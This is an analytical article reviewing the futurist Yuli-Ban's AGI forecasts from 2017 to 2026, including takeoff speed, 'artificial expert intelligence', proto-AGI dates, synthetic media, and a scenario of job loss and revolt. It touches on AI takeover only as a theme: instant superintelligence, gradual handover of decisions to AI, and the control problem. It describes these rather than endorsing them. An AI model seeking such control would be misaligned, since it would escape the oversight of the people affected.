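# Yuli-Ban's forecasts of AGI: dates, takeoff scenarios and track record

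## Who Yuli-Ban is, and the forecasts made before 2021

Yuli-Ban is the pseudonym of a futurist who has posted about artificial intelligence since the 2010s. They have written on the Reddit forums r/singularity and r/Futurology, on Future Timeline, a forum for predictions about technology and society, and on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI. They claim no expertise. Around 2020 they told LessWrong's readers that they were not "an AI expert or even an amateur" and had no clout in data science. In May 2022, when another member of the Future Timeline thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* asked them how hard it would be to build a model that keeps learning, they replied that this was beyond them and that Starspawn0, a futurist whose forecasts they had reposted earlier in the thread, might know.

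The same member had been reading Yuli's statements "here and on reddit", which links the forum account to the Reddit one. The forum spells the name Yuli Ban, without the hyphen. The current forum account has more than 5,000 posts and dates only from May 2021, but the site's blog was already describing Ban as a forum member in 2017. Ban also used *Yuli's Treasure Chest*, a forum thread for odds and ends, to write about subjects besides AI, such as virtual reality, robot kitchens and the weaknesses of democracy.

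Narrow AI is AI built for one task or a few tasks, such as a chess program. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the phrase to the researcher Ben Goertzel as the title for a book of essays. Superintelligence is AI that is more intelligent than any human. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Debates about takeoff are mostly about its speed. A fast takeoff would last days to months, and a slow one would last years or more.

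### The ladder of February 2017

In *Types of Artificial Intelligence*, a guest piece for the Future Timeline blog, Ban (2017) complained that the usual vocabulary had no term for "less-narrow AI" and proposed five levels. Weak narrow AI, such as a dollar-store calculator, does one job and never gets better at it unless a programmer updates it. Strong narrow AI learns a little within its field, as Apple's Siri does. Weak general AI learns many kinds of task and applies old lessons to new ones, even if it is no smarter overall than a worm or a mouse. Strong general AI matches a healthy human being, and super AI surpasses one.

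The distinction between strong narrow and weak general AI matters most for what came later. Yuli-Ban illustrated it with an assistant that works out its own cake recipe and is then asked for brownies. The assistant is still narrow if it has to learn everything again from the beginning, and weakly general if it adapts what it knows about cakes. Yuli-Ban believed that DeepMind had achieved weak general AI only months earlier with its "differentiable neural computer", a neural network with a separate memory that it can write to and read back. They also admitted that DeepMind had yet to demonstrate the system in any meaningful way, so the claim that weak general AI existed went well beyond the evidence.

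The piece gives two conflicting answers on how far off AGI was. One passage treats weak general AI as a sign that humanity is "right on the cusp" of the strong kind and lacks only "the proper power and training". A few paragraphs later, Yuli-Ban calls the difference between the two "vast", because weak general AI involves guessing at parts of the brain and imitating them in code, while strong general AI involves building a whole digital brain. They thought the strong kind would probably need a body as well, since no machine could become a great cook without ever tasting food. They gave no year, and holding both views would have made it hard to choose one.

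Ban had no such doubts about what follows AGI, writing that "the moment you create SGAI is the moment you create ASI" (strong general AI and artificial superintelligence). On this view, takeoff is instantaneous. Ban's argument starts with a human-level mind inside a rock, which would be worse off than a person because it could not act. A person, with one slow body, is likewise worse off than a human-level AI that could have millions of bodies.

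This argument is shaky. An AI with a million bodies could do vastly more than one person can, but the piece defines superintelligence by intellect, which extra bodies don't provide. Its closing summary also adds something the rock argument leaves out, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its gains in intelligence to make itself smarter. That process would presumably take some time.

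A post that Yuli-Ban put on the forum in 2021 or later describes a much more gradual change. AI comes to rule over decades and "in the most boring possible way", as businesses and then governments hand over decisions that people can no longer make quickly enough. Both accounts can be true, since one concerns how soon machines outthink people and the other how people give up control. But read alone, each would give a very different impression of what Yuli-Ban expected.

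### Two forecasts known from memory

Yuli-Ban later recalled making dated forecasts in 2017 about synthetic media, the text, images, sound and video that AI generates. Ban (2023), in *Digital Molecular Assemblers*, described an "epiphany" one night early that December. Ban says they have hyperphantasia, unusually vivid mental imagery, and can play whole films and concerts in their head. They wondered whether a computer could be made to hallucinate such things onto a screen, and decided after a modest amount of research that it could. They thought the first big public demonstrations were likely about five years off, which means around the end of 2022. They expected AI that could reliably synthesize any sort of media in ten to fifteen years at most, which means between the end of 2027 and the end of 2032.

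They also expected generative adversarial networks (GANs) to drive the change. In a GAN, one neural network produces fakes and another tries to tell them from real examples, and training them against each other improves both. Yuli-Ban did not expect films or 3D worlds to take off before 2027, and thought that none of the tools would run on a home computer within five years. They assumed that AI would learn to draw roughly as a person does, with simple shapes first and faces and complicated scenes much later.

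All of this comes from a 2023 text, written when ChatGPT and the image generators were already famous, and people tend to remember their old predictions kindly. But Ban also volunteered misses, which someone polishing their record would more likely have left out: GANs were the wrong technology, AI did not learn like an art student, and one of the image generators did run on home computers. Ban also remembered losing confidence in 2018 and 2019, when there was so little visible progress that the forecast began to look far too bold.

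Around that time, Yuli-Ban submitted a Reddit thread of anime faces made with StyleGAN, a GAN whose code Nvidia released in early 2019. When a commenter complained that the program got the eyes right about half the time, Yuli-Ban replied with several good examples, then conceded that the last "could use some work". The thread shows that they were following GANs closely when they say they were, but it contains nothing about five years or fifteen. The label beside their name was "Esoteric Singularitarian". A Singularitarian is someone who looks forward to the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. By 2023 they had disavowed the movement, partly because they disliked the people in it.

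The other remembered forecast has less evidence behind it. In early 2026 Yuli-Ban wrote that in 2017 or 2018 they had predicted a decade full of AI models that were more than narrow but less than general, which people would keep calling AGI "every few weeks". They had looked for the original post but could not find it. The claim rests on their memory from about eight years earlier, and such models were common by the time they wrote, so hindsight may have shaped it.

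Two older texts come close to recording this forecast. In a blog piece of February 2017, Yuli-Ban already had the idea of an in-between AI. But they also called a DeepMind system "general" when hardly anyone had tested it, which is more or less the habit they later remembered predicting in others. Around 2020 they complained on LessWrong that any talk of "increasingly generalized AI" led some listeners to think AGI was closer than it was. That is the same worry, but they described it as a present problem. The only evidence that they forecast it for the 2020s is their own later account.

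### Artificial expert intelligence and the "AGI fallacy"

That LessWrong post contains the most developed thinking Yuli-Ban published in these years. It seems to date from late 2019 or the first half of 2020, because Yuli-Ban discusses MuZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind unveiled in November 2019, and GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI released in stages during 2019, but not the far larger GPT-3 of May 2020.

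They began from the three categories that the press uses: AI that does one thing, AI that does everything, and AI that does everything better than any human ever could. Between the first and the second lies an enormous gap, and Yuli-Ban, who said the question had been on their mind since about 2015, could not see how the field would cross it in one jump. Something had to come in between. Their candidate was AI that can learn generally, but only inside one field of related tasks. They named it artificial expert intelligence, or AXI, because a human expert likewise knows a few connected subjects well without knowing everything. (They also liked that the acronym sounded "suitably cyberpunk".)

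One example was MuZero, a single design that had mastered more than 50 games. The other was GPT-2. It could only continue a piece of text, but many things can be written as text, including poems, scripts, music files, rudimentary images and the moves of a chess game. Yuli-Ban imagined a match between the two systems.

GPT-2 is a better example of AXI than MuZero. Yuli-Ban acknowledged that MuZero had to be retrained for each kind of game, so it would count as narrow by their own 2017 baking test, in which a narrow system forgets how to bake cakes when it learns to bake brownies. GPT-2 gained many abilities from training on one task. But Yuli-Ban went much further, reasoning that because all digital data is a kind of language, a language generator could in theory do anything a computer can do. If so, the "field" in which AXI is general includes most office work, and the distinction between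 AXI and AGI becomes less clear.

Why would a new category matter to anyone making forecasts? Yuli-Ban's answer was a mistake that they called the AGI fallacy, a cousin of the better-known "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling something AI once a machine can do it. The fallacy has three steps:

1. Task X needs AGI.
2. AGI is Z years away, say 50.
3. So task X is about 50 years away too.

The reasoning is valid, since if X needs AGI, it cannot arrive before AGI does. But people tend to take for granted that X needs AGI, and assumptions of this kind had failed repeatedly, as narrow systems kept doing things that earlier researchers had been sure would take general intelligence. If X doesn't need AGI, the 50-year wait doesn't apply to it, and it might be five years away, or two. A forecaster doesn't have to be certain of this, because a one-in-three chance that something short of AGI will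 be enough is also a one-in-three chance that the 50-year wait doesn't apply.

Their worked example was a five-minute, photorealistic video of a person talking. It sounds like a job for AGI. The system has to invent a person, make that person move naturally, write the words, produce the voice and keep the whole thing coherent for five minutes. Taken one at a time, though, these are jobs for a generator of images, of motion, of text or of speech, and with the right tools the whole might turn out to be relatively easy. Someone who files convincing fake video under "needs AGI" will worry about it as much as they worry about their grandchildren going to college. Someone who thinks it could be here within five years has a reason to prepare. (The five years were part of the illustration. Yuli-Ban did not commit to a date for such a video.)

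This argument works well against lazy forecasting. It is less helpful for deciding which tasks need AGI, and Yuli-Ban granted that some tasks do need something more general. Breaking a task into parts is a reasonable first check, but it can miss what holds the parts together. In the video example, a list of separate generators leaves out how to keep the video coherent for five minutes.

The figure of 50 years simplified what they took expert opinion to be. They wrote that most experts put AGI at 2045 at the earliest, that working data scientists leaned towards the 2060s at the earliest, and that the most conservative estimates ran into the next century. Bayesian Investor's *Do AI Experts Exist?* (2017) quotes a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2062. So the 2060s were about right, but as the middle of expert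 opinion rather than the earliest date, and an even chance by 2062 leaves plenty of room for AGI to arrive sooner. The same researchers put the automation of all human jobs 120 years away, even though the two questions are nearly the same, which suggests that none of these dates was very solid.

Other people in the field were far more optimistic. Future Timeline (2018) reported a poll at a conference on human-level AI in which nearly 40% of respondents expected AGI within five to ten years and another 28% within two decades. People who attend such a conference are hardly a neutral sample, but "2045 at the earliest" doesn't describe what most of them expected. The argument holds either way, although the fallacy can do less harm the sooner AGI is due. A false first step can throw a forecast off by decades if AGI is 50 years away, but by five years at most if AGI is five years away.

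None of those dates was Yuli-Ban's own. The evidence for their views before 2021 is the 2017 guest piece, the LessWrong post, the Reddit thread and what they recalled in 2022, 2023 and 2026. It contains no year for AGI. A possible reason is that in the 2010s, as they recalled in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, AGI could have been "anywhere from ten to hundreds of years away as far as you knew".

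The idea of AXI helped them deal with that uncertainty, because it separated the date of AGI from the date of the upheaval. Fake video and automated writing could arrive early while AGI remained far off. This is also why they disliked the term "proto-AGI" for systems like GPT-2. It implied that such a system needed only more power and more tasks to become AGI, whereas they thought AGI required a different architecture. They offered no technical argument for this, and in 2017 they had written that only power and training were missing. By May 2022 they were using "proto-AGI" in their own forecasts.

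## 2021 to 2023: proto-AGI within two to five years

Between 9 and 11 May 2022, Yuli-Ban wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* that "at least proto-AGI" was almost certainly "no more than two to five years away", whereas a few years earlier AGI could have been ten years away or hundreds. The wording is ambiguous because "no more than" sets a limit but is followed by a range. The natural reading is that proto-AGI would probably arrive between May 2024 and May 2027, and that any later arrival would count as a miss.

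They didn't say what would count as proto-AGI. "At least" also left room for full AGI in the same period, without promising it.

### Scale, and what it had to wait for

Yuli-Ban's reason was scale, meaning bigger neural networks trained on more data with more computing power. When another member suggested that scale might be all AI had ever needed, Yuli-Ban partly agreed, but replied that clever programming still mattered because someone had to make good use of the scale. They cited Neanderthals, who had bigger brains than modern humans on average but were, as far as anyone can tell, less intelligent because their brains were structured differently. In their next post, they dropped this qualification and asked why the field had needed 70 years to realize that "scale was all we needed".

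They answered that nobody could have tried it sooner. A model like GPT-3 needs enormous amounts of text and computing. The internet, Wikipedia, digitized books and hundreds of millions of people with smartphones had to exist first to supply the text, as did cloud storage and very large computers. Researchers in the 1960s had a network of about five machines and supercomputers that could store a few megabytes. On this account, the failures of earlier AI research are weak evidence of how hard AGI is, because the crucial experiment was impossible at the time. It also explains why Yuli-Ban found the 2010s so frustrating, because AGI seemed close but nobody knew that scale was the missing ingredient.

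That explains well why nobody discovered the value of scale in 1970, but it doesn't show that scale is enough, as the forecast assumes. To get from "scaling works" to "two to five years", Yuli-Ban would have needed some idea of how fast models were growing and how much more growth proto-AGI would take. They gave neither, so the figure looks more like an impression from the pace of news than a calculation. Their list of necessities was also too long. It included exascale supercomputers, but OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by 2020, two years before the first exascale machine appeared in the official rankings.

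They also guessed, without giving reasons, that OpenAI or Baidu, the Chinese search company, would reach AGI first, and that DeepMind's system would be the "best and most intelligent" when it came.

A bolder post from earlier that spring predicts personal assistants like Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*, by 2025. It also predicts that by 2024 at the latest, a machine will pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person. The post appears in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* above Yuli-Ban's signature line, but Yuli-Ban often reposted other people's predictions there, so it may not be theirs. Another member asked whether Samantha wasn't already AGI, or very close to it.

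### Gato

On 12 May, within days of the forecast, DeepMind announced Gato, a single neural network trained on 604 tasks. Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same learned weights. DeepMind converted words, image patches, button presses and robot joint movements into items in a sequence, and Gato predicted the next item, much as GPT-3 predicts the next piece of text.

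Unlike MuZero, Gato needed no retraining between tasks. In the terms of the 2017 baking test, it could make both cakes and brownies without forgetting how to make either, but it was much less clear that learning to make one helped it make the other.

Yuli-Ban would not call Gato AGI or even proto-AGI, because it was "still too small and weak". It had about 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. But Yuli-Ban thought generality mattered far more than strength, because superhuman narrow AI had existed for decades and nothing as general as Gato had existed before. They warned that DeepMind now only had to scale it up.

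In a later post, Yuli-Ban was more torn about Gato. They found it exciting because it was a "proof of concept for AI generality", and because people had begun to take AGI seriously and to discuss the control problem, which is how to keep AI under human control once it is smarter than people. They were frustrated because people were crediting Gato with abilities it didn't have. People would look into it, find it impressive "but not THAT impressive", and wonder what the fuss over AGI was about. Yuli-Ban thought another forum member, Funkervogt, had described Gato best, as a "less-narrow AI" somewhere between narrow and general. Yuli-Ban had used the same phrase in 2017, but didn't mention AXI in this post.

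These comments come closest to defining proto-AGI in the 2022 posts. They describe a system roughly as general as Gato and a good deal more capable. They don't specify how much more capable, or at which tasks, so the forecast is easier to satisfy than its confident tone suggests.

### The Metaculus jump

Around the same time, Yuli-Ban noticed that the date "for when AGI will be realized" on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one estimate, had suddenly moved from 2042 to 2029 within a month. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had long given 2029 as the year for human-level AI. Since 2020, the Metaculus date had almost always been in the 2040s or very late 2030s. By the time Yuli-Ban edited the post, it was 2027.

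"AGI" was probably the wrong word for what Metaculus users were forecasting. The surviving part of the link in the post fits the site's question about "weakly general" AI, and a Reddit comment that Yuli-Ban had reposted about the same slide in the forecast also uses the term "Weak AGI". That question required one system to pass a handful of tests, including a text-based Turing test, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and an old Atari game. A system could pass them all and still be unable to do most people's jobs. The Reddit commenter expected weak AGI by 2032 but AGI only between 2039 and 2047.

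If this was the question, the jump supports Yuli-Ban's forecast better than it supports the headline they gave it. Weakly general AI sounds a lot like proto-AGI, and 2027 is the last year of their window. But the support is weak, because the Metaculus users and Yuli-Ban were reacting to the same few weeks of announcements, so their forecasts were hardly independent. The Metaculus estimate was also never very firm if it could move 15 years in about a month.

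### A model that is trained once

Yuli-Ban did not expect scale alone to fix everything. The member who had been reading Yuli-Ban's statements on Reddit took them to mean that a model that keeps learning, plus scale, would be "not proto but real AGI". Yuli-Ban explained that existing models fell short because transformers, the type of neural network behind both GPT-3 and Gato, are "trained once and that's it". Yuli-Ban said Starspawn0 had taught them about this limitation. GPT-3 had no information about events after its training. A user could supply news in a conversation, and GPT-3 could use it until the conversation ended, but the network itself did not change. Yuli-Ban concluded that continual learning would take "an entirely new kind of architecture".

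The inability to retain lessons from one day to the next was a real weakness, and it would make even a very capable model a poor office worker. The claim about architecture is harder to defend. A transformer's design allows further training, and developers do this whenever they fine-tune one. Further training costs money and can damage the model's existing knowledge, but better training methods might solve those problems without a new design. Even the long Starspawn0 text that Yuli-Ban had reposted on 11 May suggested fine-tuning as a way to give models lasting skills.

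The objection does make the forecast more coherent, though. If scale was enough for proto-AGI but AGI required a new invention, Yuli-Ban could confidently date proto-AGI without dating AGI. In these posts, Yuli-Ban gave no date for AGI.

### The imagination engine

They were more specific about synthetic media. *Digital Molecular Assemblers*, which LessWrong dates to 28 February 2023, recounts the epiphany of 2017 but also makes its own forecasts. The main one is the "imagination engine", a single program that turns a typed, spoken or thought prompt into anything a screen and speakers can present, such as a film, an album, a game or an entire fantasy world. Yuli-Ban could not place it "any further out than the late 2020s", even if AGI were not imminent. So they saw the engine as another task that people wrongly assumed to need AGI.

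The title refers to a molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds objects molecule by molecule. If it can make an apple, it can make a brick, and an ornate cup is no harder for it than a plain one. Digital media likewise consist of pixels and audio samples, so a program that controls both can in principle produce any picture or sound. Yuli-Ban therefore expected that once AI could make cartoons at all, it would match Pixar "right out of the gate", because the only difference between a cheap cartoon and a $100 million film would be the prompt. This contradicted the common expectation that AI would manage crude cartoons first, good animation some years later and live action perhaps twenty years on.

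Their evidence was Midjourney, an image generator that took about as long to make a childlike stick figure as an image in the style of Michelangelo. But equal time doesn't mean equal difficulty, because the program does the same amount of arithmetic for both pictures, and the quality of the second depends on what it has learned. Unlike a single picture, a film also needs characters who look the same throughout and a plot that makes sense. They acknowledge in the essay that the tools of the day could not keep long works coherent. The argument supports the narrower claim that short clips could look expensive early on, well before AI could make a good film.

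In the essay, Yuli-Ban also admits that their recent forecasts were already out of date. In 2022 they had revised their 2017 predictions to be "a bit more deliberately liberal". Less than a year later, things they had thought reasonable for 2027 seemed likely by 2024. They didn't say which things, so nobody can check the new date against the old one. Still, the drop from a five-year estimate to about one year within months suggests that the field was moving fast and that their next estimate should be treated with caution.

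Yuli-Ban also expected the novelty of synthetic media to wear off. Perhaps two-thirds of people's use of it would be watching, listening and light tinkering, and pornography would be the most popular use "by a sickeningly profound distance". They predicted that AI would make or edit 99% of all media, but that 95% of that would be throwaway. Perhaps a tenth of people would insist on making things mostly by hand, and human art would survive as a craft. They gave no calculation for any of the percentages.

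In an undated forum post, Yuli-Ban argued that artists' careers would probably disappear first, before manual work, because a picture needs only data while a plumber's job needs a capable robot. People could still make art alongside machines, just as they can bake five cakes while a robot bakes 100 without anyone being worse off, but a bakery with an order for 100 has no use for the slower human bakers. Yuli-Ban thought that pop artists, fashion models and stock musicians might be working one year and out of work the next.

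### Doom, by machine or by mob

Near the end of the media essay, Yuli-Ban writes, "Of course, AI or societal collapse will likely kill us all," but doesn't argue for the claim there. The fear of AI also appears in an older LessWrong post, which opens by calling it "commonly accepted around these parts" that humanity is doomed because there has been no real attempt to solve the control problem. The post puts the chances of doom at "high, if not 100%", although it says more substantial efforts might still come.

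Yuli-Ban set out the case for expecting societal collapse in *Something Unfathomable* (2023), which begins "I fear I may be becoming a mini-Yudkowsky." Eliezer Yudkowsky is the AI theorist best known for arguing that superintelligence will kill everyone. The essay mentions his "infamous podcast" of 20 February 2023 and precedes the media essay of 28 February, so Yuli-Ban must have published it between those dates. LessWrong's *Technological Unemployment* page gives the subtitle as "Unaligned Humanity and how we're racing against death with death". In AI safety, alignment means getting an AI to want what people want. Yuli-Ban applied the idea to humanity, arguing that most people do not want what the builders of superintelligence want, and might wreck the project before a superintelligence could kill anyone.

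In February 2023, Yuli-Ban finally gave a date for AGI, writing that general AI was "within five years at most", which means by February 2028. They also gave a 95% chance of AGI within the decade. They didn't mention continual learning, which they had seen as the obstacle nine months earlier. ChatGPT had changed their view. GPT-2 had convinced them that AGI was possible, but ChatGPT was the first system that made it feel "truly tangible". Then, in January 2023, they had a crisis of confidence and decided that diminishing returns would rule out runaway self-improvement by AI. By late February they considered that an overcorrection. Their views had swung so far in two months that the 95% is better evidence of their mood than of the odds.

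In Yuli-Ban's scenario, people adapted to cars, television and smartphones because those came years apart and left most careers intact, but AI arrives everywhere at once and eliminates those careers. Unemployment passes 50%. The US government hands out $1,000 to $3,000 a month, which prevents unrest for some weeks. But most people earned more than that, and they wanted a future as well as an income. They also hear technology leaders promising that their grandchildren will live inside computers. A "billion screaming Luddites" then smash the data centers, kill researchers and bomb the young superintelligence. Yuli-Ban called this a dramatization, but didn't expect the real events to be "much different".

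The revolt depends on AGI arriving before there are enough capable robots. In 2017 Yuli-Ban expected superintelligence to follow AGI instantly. Now they thought an AGI would need human help with science and industry for several years, because robots would still be too few and too limited. They also thought machines able to control crowds were probably another decade away, so a mob could win.

Commenters raised several objections to this. One asked how an AI without hands could take manual workers' jobs. Yuli-Ban replied that professional work made up about 60% of the American economy, so if AI automated half of it within five years, 30% of jobs would go. That would be enough to cause serious unrest, they argued, since unemployment as low as 15% had done so before. To reach 50%, Yuli-Ban had to assume that robots would also take a good share of physical work, which is hard to reconcile with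 robots too limited to guard a building.

Other commenters doubted that the mob would win, or even form. They argued that a government made rich by AI could hire vast numbers of police, that personalized chatbots could distract potential rebels or report them, and that nuclear weapons and climate change had never produced a mass uprising. Yuli-Ban replied to the last point that neither had taken away hundreds of millions of incomes at once. That is fair, but the Great Depression, which Yuli-Ban also brought up, came closer. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed at its worst, and the country had no revolution. Yuli-Ban's explanation was that few people in the 1930s thought the jobs were gone for good, whereas workers displaced by AI would see 30% unemployment as the floor. That difference might be decisive, but it is a guess about what people would believe in a situation nobody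 has been in.

Yuli-Ban was also less certain in the comments than in the essay. They conceded that the danger would drop "dramatically" if the job losses came gradually, since people are easily amused. Their remedy was to slow AI research and deliberately keep pointless jobs while the culture got used to life without work. They thought this could be done with another 30 or 40 years, but they saw no major economy trying.

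## 2024 to 2026: AGI as an abrupt threshold, and what follows it

Soon after the February 2023 essays, Yuli-Ban took a break from futurology. On LessWrong, "almost exactly a year" after the break began (probably in early 2024), they attributed it to Yudkowsky and his predictions of "absolute and unquestionable doom". By August they were writing about a different danger, that the public had stopped expecting much from AI.

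### The coffee table

In *On agentic generalist models*, a LessWrong post from about 27 August 2024, Yuli-Ban argued that skeptics were judging AI by the worst way of using it. The post started from a message by Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, who said that people usually have language models such as GPT-4 write an answer from start to finish without revising. He compared this to making someone type an essay with no backspace key. Yuli-Ban extended the comparison by imagining the typist with a gun to the back of their head. Anyone would become an "autocomplete on steroids" under those conditions, so the insult describes how people prompt the model and doesn't settle what else it can do.

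The alternative is an agent, a program that lets the model plan, use tools, check its work and try again. Ng's figures came from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of them in one pass, and GPT-4 solved 67.0%. Inside an agent loop, GPT-3.5 solved up to 95.1%, a larger improvement than switching to GPT-4 gave.

Yuli-Ban argued that GPT-4 with agents would feel like GPT-6, and that giving even fairly old models every available tool would look like five years of progress overnight. Yuli-Ban compared people who thought AI had reached its limit to someone touching the underside of a coffee table and mistaking it for the roof of a stadium.

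Programming exercises are a favorable case, though, because a computer can run the code and return an error message. There is no comparable check for a business plan. Ng's figures show that one-pass answers understate what a model can do, but not that the difference equals five years of progress. Yuli-Ban also suggested that GPT-2, from 2019, might match GPT-4 on short texts if it had agents. That is harder to believe, because a loop can help only if the model recognizes a better answer when it produces one.

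Yuli-Ban still thought scale mattered, because bigger models would get more out of the same tools. Their analogy was *Homo habilis*, an early human with less than half our brain size, who would soon learn to crack nuts with a hammer but might never learn to build a house with one. But they warned that GPT-5 might not be a "massive" leap if OpenAI only made it larger.

They also complained that the laboratories had done "virtually nothing" with agents in the past year. A commenter disagreed and pointed to public rankings full of agents, many of them better than Devin, the coding agent that Yuli-Ban had singled out. This also weakens the forecast, because if agents were already common and AI did not feel five years more advanced, the jump would have to come from much better agents.

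Yuli-Ban gave no year for AGI in the post but predicted that people who had dismissed AI as a scam would panic when the next generation arrived, because they would not have prepared for something they thought impossible. Yuli-Ban blamed the companies for much of this disbelief, since they kept their work secret and told the public little beyond cryptic hints on Twitter.

### General capability without general function

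By early 2026, when Yuli-Ban returned to the question of AGI in another LessWrong post, they had become more skeptical of current AI. In 2024 they had insisted that large models "really do construct world models" and possess understanding, and had blamed users for the models' apparent failings. Now they thought that current AI lacked the world model it needed to cope with surprises.

The new argument depends on a distinction between general capability and general function. A model has general capability if it can do many kinds of task, as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can. It has general function if it can learn and handle any task, including unforeseen problems. Yuli-Ban called the existing models "expanded narrow" intelligence, a new description of AXI, their old category between narrow and general AI. They thought Gato was closer to proto-AGI than most of the leading models of 2026, but even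 Gato could not keep learning or reason abstractly about the world. By this standard, people who announced in January 2026 that AGI had arrived had mistaken general capability for AGI.

Yuli-Ban's test for general function is "universal task automation", the technical ability to do every task in every job with no human correcting errors. They compared using this term to calling UFOs "UAPs", which removes some of the mystique but refers to the same phenomenon. A machine could pass the test without thinking like a person or being conscious, and they doubted that many people would call the first AGIs sapient.

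Yuli-Ban credited Isaac Arthur, a science-fiction author and YouTuber, with the idea that machines automate tasks rather than jobs. Yuli-Ban wrote that in 70 years automation had eliminated only one job title, that of the human "computers" who did calculations for a living. That is slightly too strong, since automatic elevators replaced nearly all elevator operators, but such cases are rare.

Yuli-Ban's main example is the supermarket clerk. Scanners and conveyor belts do much of the clerk's work, and a modern store could not run without them. Stores still need clerks to deal with problems like crushed tomatoes, missing barcodes and angry customers. Self-checkout doesn't count as automating the job, because it hands the clerk's work to the shopper. They thought anyone who wanted a fully automated supermarket would do better to build a kind of warehouse, designed around what robots can't do,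 that customers order from remotely.

They call these awkward cases "chaos". For example, a robot arm may be picking widgets off a belt when one falls and rolls under a table. A simple arm keeps grabbing at the air or stops with an error code. A more advanced system may notice that something is wrong and call a person. A universal machine works out where the widget has gone, fetches it and goes back to work.

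The same standard rules out coding models. Yuli-Ban had yet to see one that could work in any programming language and fix its code "without a human telling it it made a mistake". Their own 2024 post shows that the second half of this claim was out of date, because the agent loop that took GPT-3.5 to 95.1% lets a model correct its code with no human involved. More plausibly, coding models still made some mistakes they couldn't catch, but people do too, which is why programmers review each other's code. No one person could do every job, either. A machine that passed this test would be far beyond any individual human from its first day, although Yuli-Ban describes the first AGIs as "in many ways" human-level.

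### Superfluid helium

Helium becomes a liquid at about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. It bubbles as it cools further, until at about 2.2 degrees, the "lambda point", the bubbling stops and the helium becomes a superfluid, which can flow through extremely narrow gaps without friction.

Yuli-Ban compared current AI to the ordinary liquid. In their view, clever programming can automate 20%, 50% or 80% of tasks, but friction remains as long as a person has to deal with the chaos. Once a system can fix its own errors, predict outcomes and cope with situations unlike its training, "resistance drops to zero". They concluded that people who see every new model as a step closer to AGI are arguably missing the point.

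That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison, because every drop in temperature brings helium closer to the lambda point, even while it still looks like an ordinary liquid. The transition is also less abrupt than Yuli-Ban suggests. Helium's flow through a very fine tube changes suddenly at the lambda point, but only a small part of the liquid behaves as a superfluid just below it, and that part grows as the temperature falls. Whether the arrival of AGI looks abrupt may likewise depend on what people measure.

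A better argument for a threshold is that a small, smooth improvement in reliability can take an AI from needing constant supervision to needing very little. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, and a single uncorrected error at any step ruins the result. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it finishes the job unaided less than 1% of the time (0.95^100 is about 0.006). Raising per-step accuracy by about five percentage points changes this greatly: at 99% the AI succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

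But jobs differ in how many steps they have and how serious an error is, so they would reach their thresholds at different times. Thousands of small jumps spread over many years would look like gradual change across the whole economy.

The need for a human can also shrink without ending. *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Yuli-Ban that AI can't function in the world unless it can handle constant novelty. It quotes Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, as saying in 2025 that driverless cars depend on people in "very elaborate teleoperation centers". By Yuli-Ban's standard, those cars have not crossed the threshold. But it matters a great deal to taxi drivers whether one remote worker oversees two cars or two hundred, and that number can rise month by month.

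Some people doubt that replacement is the right thing to look for. *What will be left for us to work on?* is a talk from the "AI as normal technology" school, whose members expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution but deny that it is a break with all earlier technology. The talk raises the possibility that AI will make workers more capable instead of replacing them. Yuli-Ban's supermarket example fits this rather well, since the scanner made the clerk more productive and the clerk kept the job.

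For the whole economy to cross a threshold at once, AI would have to be missing one ability that holds it back everywhere. A good candidate is the ability to pick up new skills by itself, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discusses in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the value of human workers, who don't need a separate training process built for each small part of their job. If AI could learn this way, the handicap would disappear in laboratories, offices and shops at about the same time, and a company could copy what one instance had learned to all the others.

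This is the best reply to the view that automation spreads task by task, but it works only if chaos is a single problem. Dealing with the angry customer takes tact, while getting the widget from under the table takes a robot that can reach it. Learning on the job would help with both, but it wouldn't let a fixed arm move around, and Yuli-Ban grants that the lack of a suitable body may be what stops the machine. A sudden change in office work therefore seems quite possible, but physical work would follow more slowly as companies build the robots, so automation wouldn't reach every task in every job at once.

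A sudden jump in AI's abilities doesn't have to transform the economy suddenly. Yuli-Ban allows for this by counting the threshold as crossed if AI could do every task, even if the law keeps it out of half of all jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between having AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and having AI do half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Someone who correctly predicts the date of AGI could therefore still be wrong by a decade about when they might lose their job.

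### "Within a year or two"

In the same early 2026 post, Yuli-Ban wrote that a "mere" general-function model "could be built within a year or two". This was more tentative than their February 2023 claim that general AI was "within five years at most", but both forecasts end in about early 2028. Their standard for proto-AGI had risen a great deal, from what seemed to be something like a more capable Gato in 2022 to a system that could handle "100% of tasks at 100% of jobs".

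They added that the builder might be someone unexpected, because nearly all the major laboratories might be pursuing the wrong method. A June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* describes a similar view. Language models might keep improving at some things while always being bad at others that matter more, just as chess engines get better with every version but still aren't going to take over the world. If that is right, rising test scores are weak evidence of how close AGI is. But it would also make any date for AGI very hard to defend, because AGI would depend on a new idea, and nobody knows when someone will have it.

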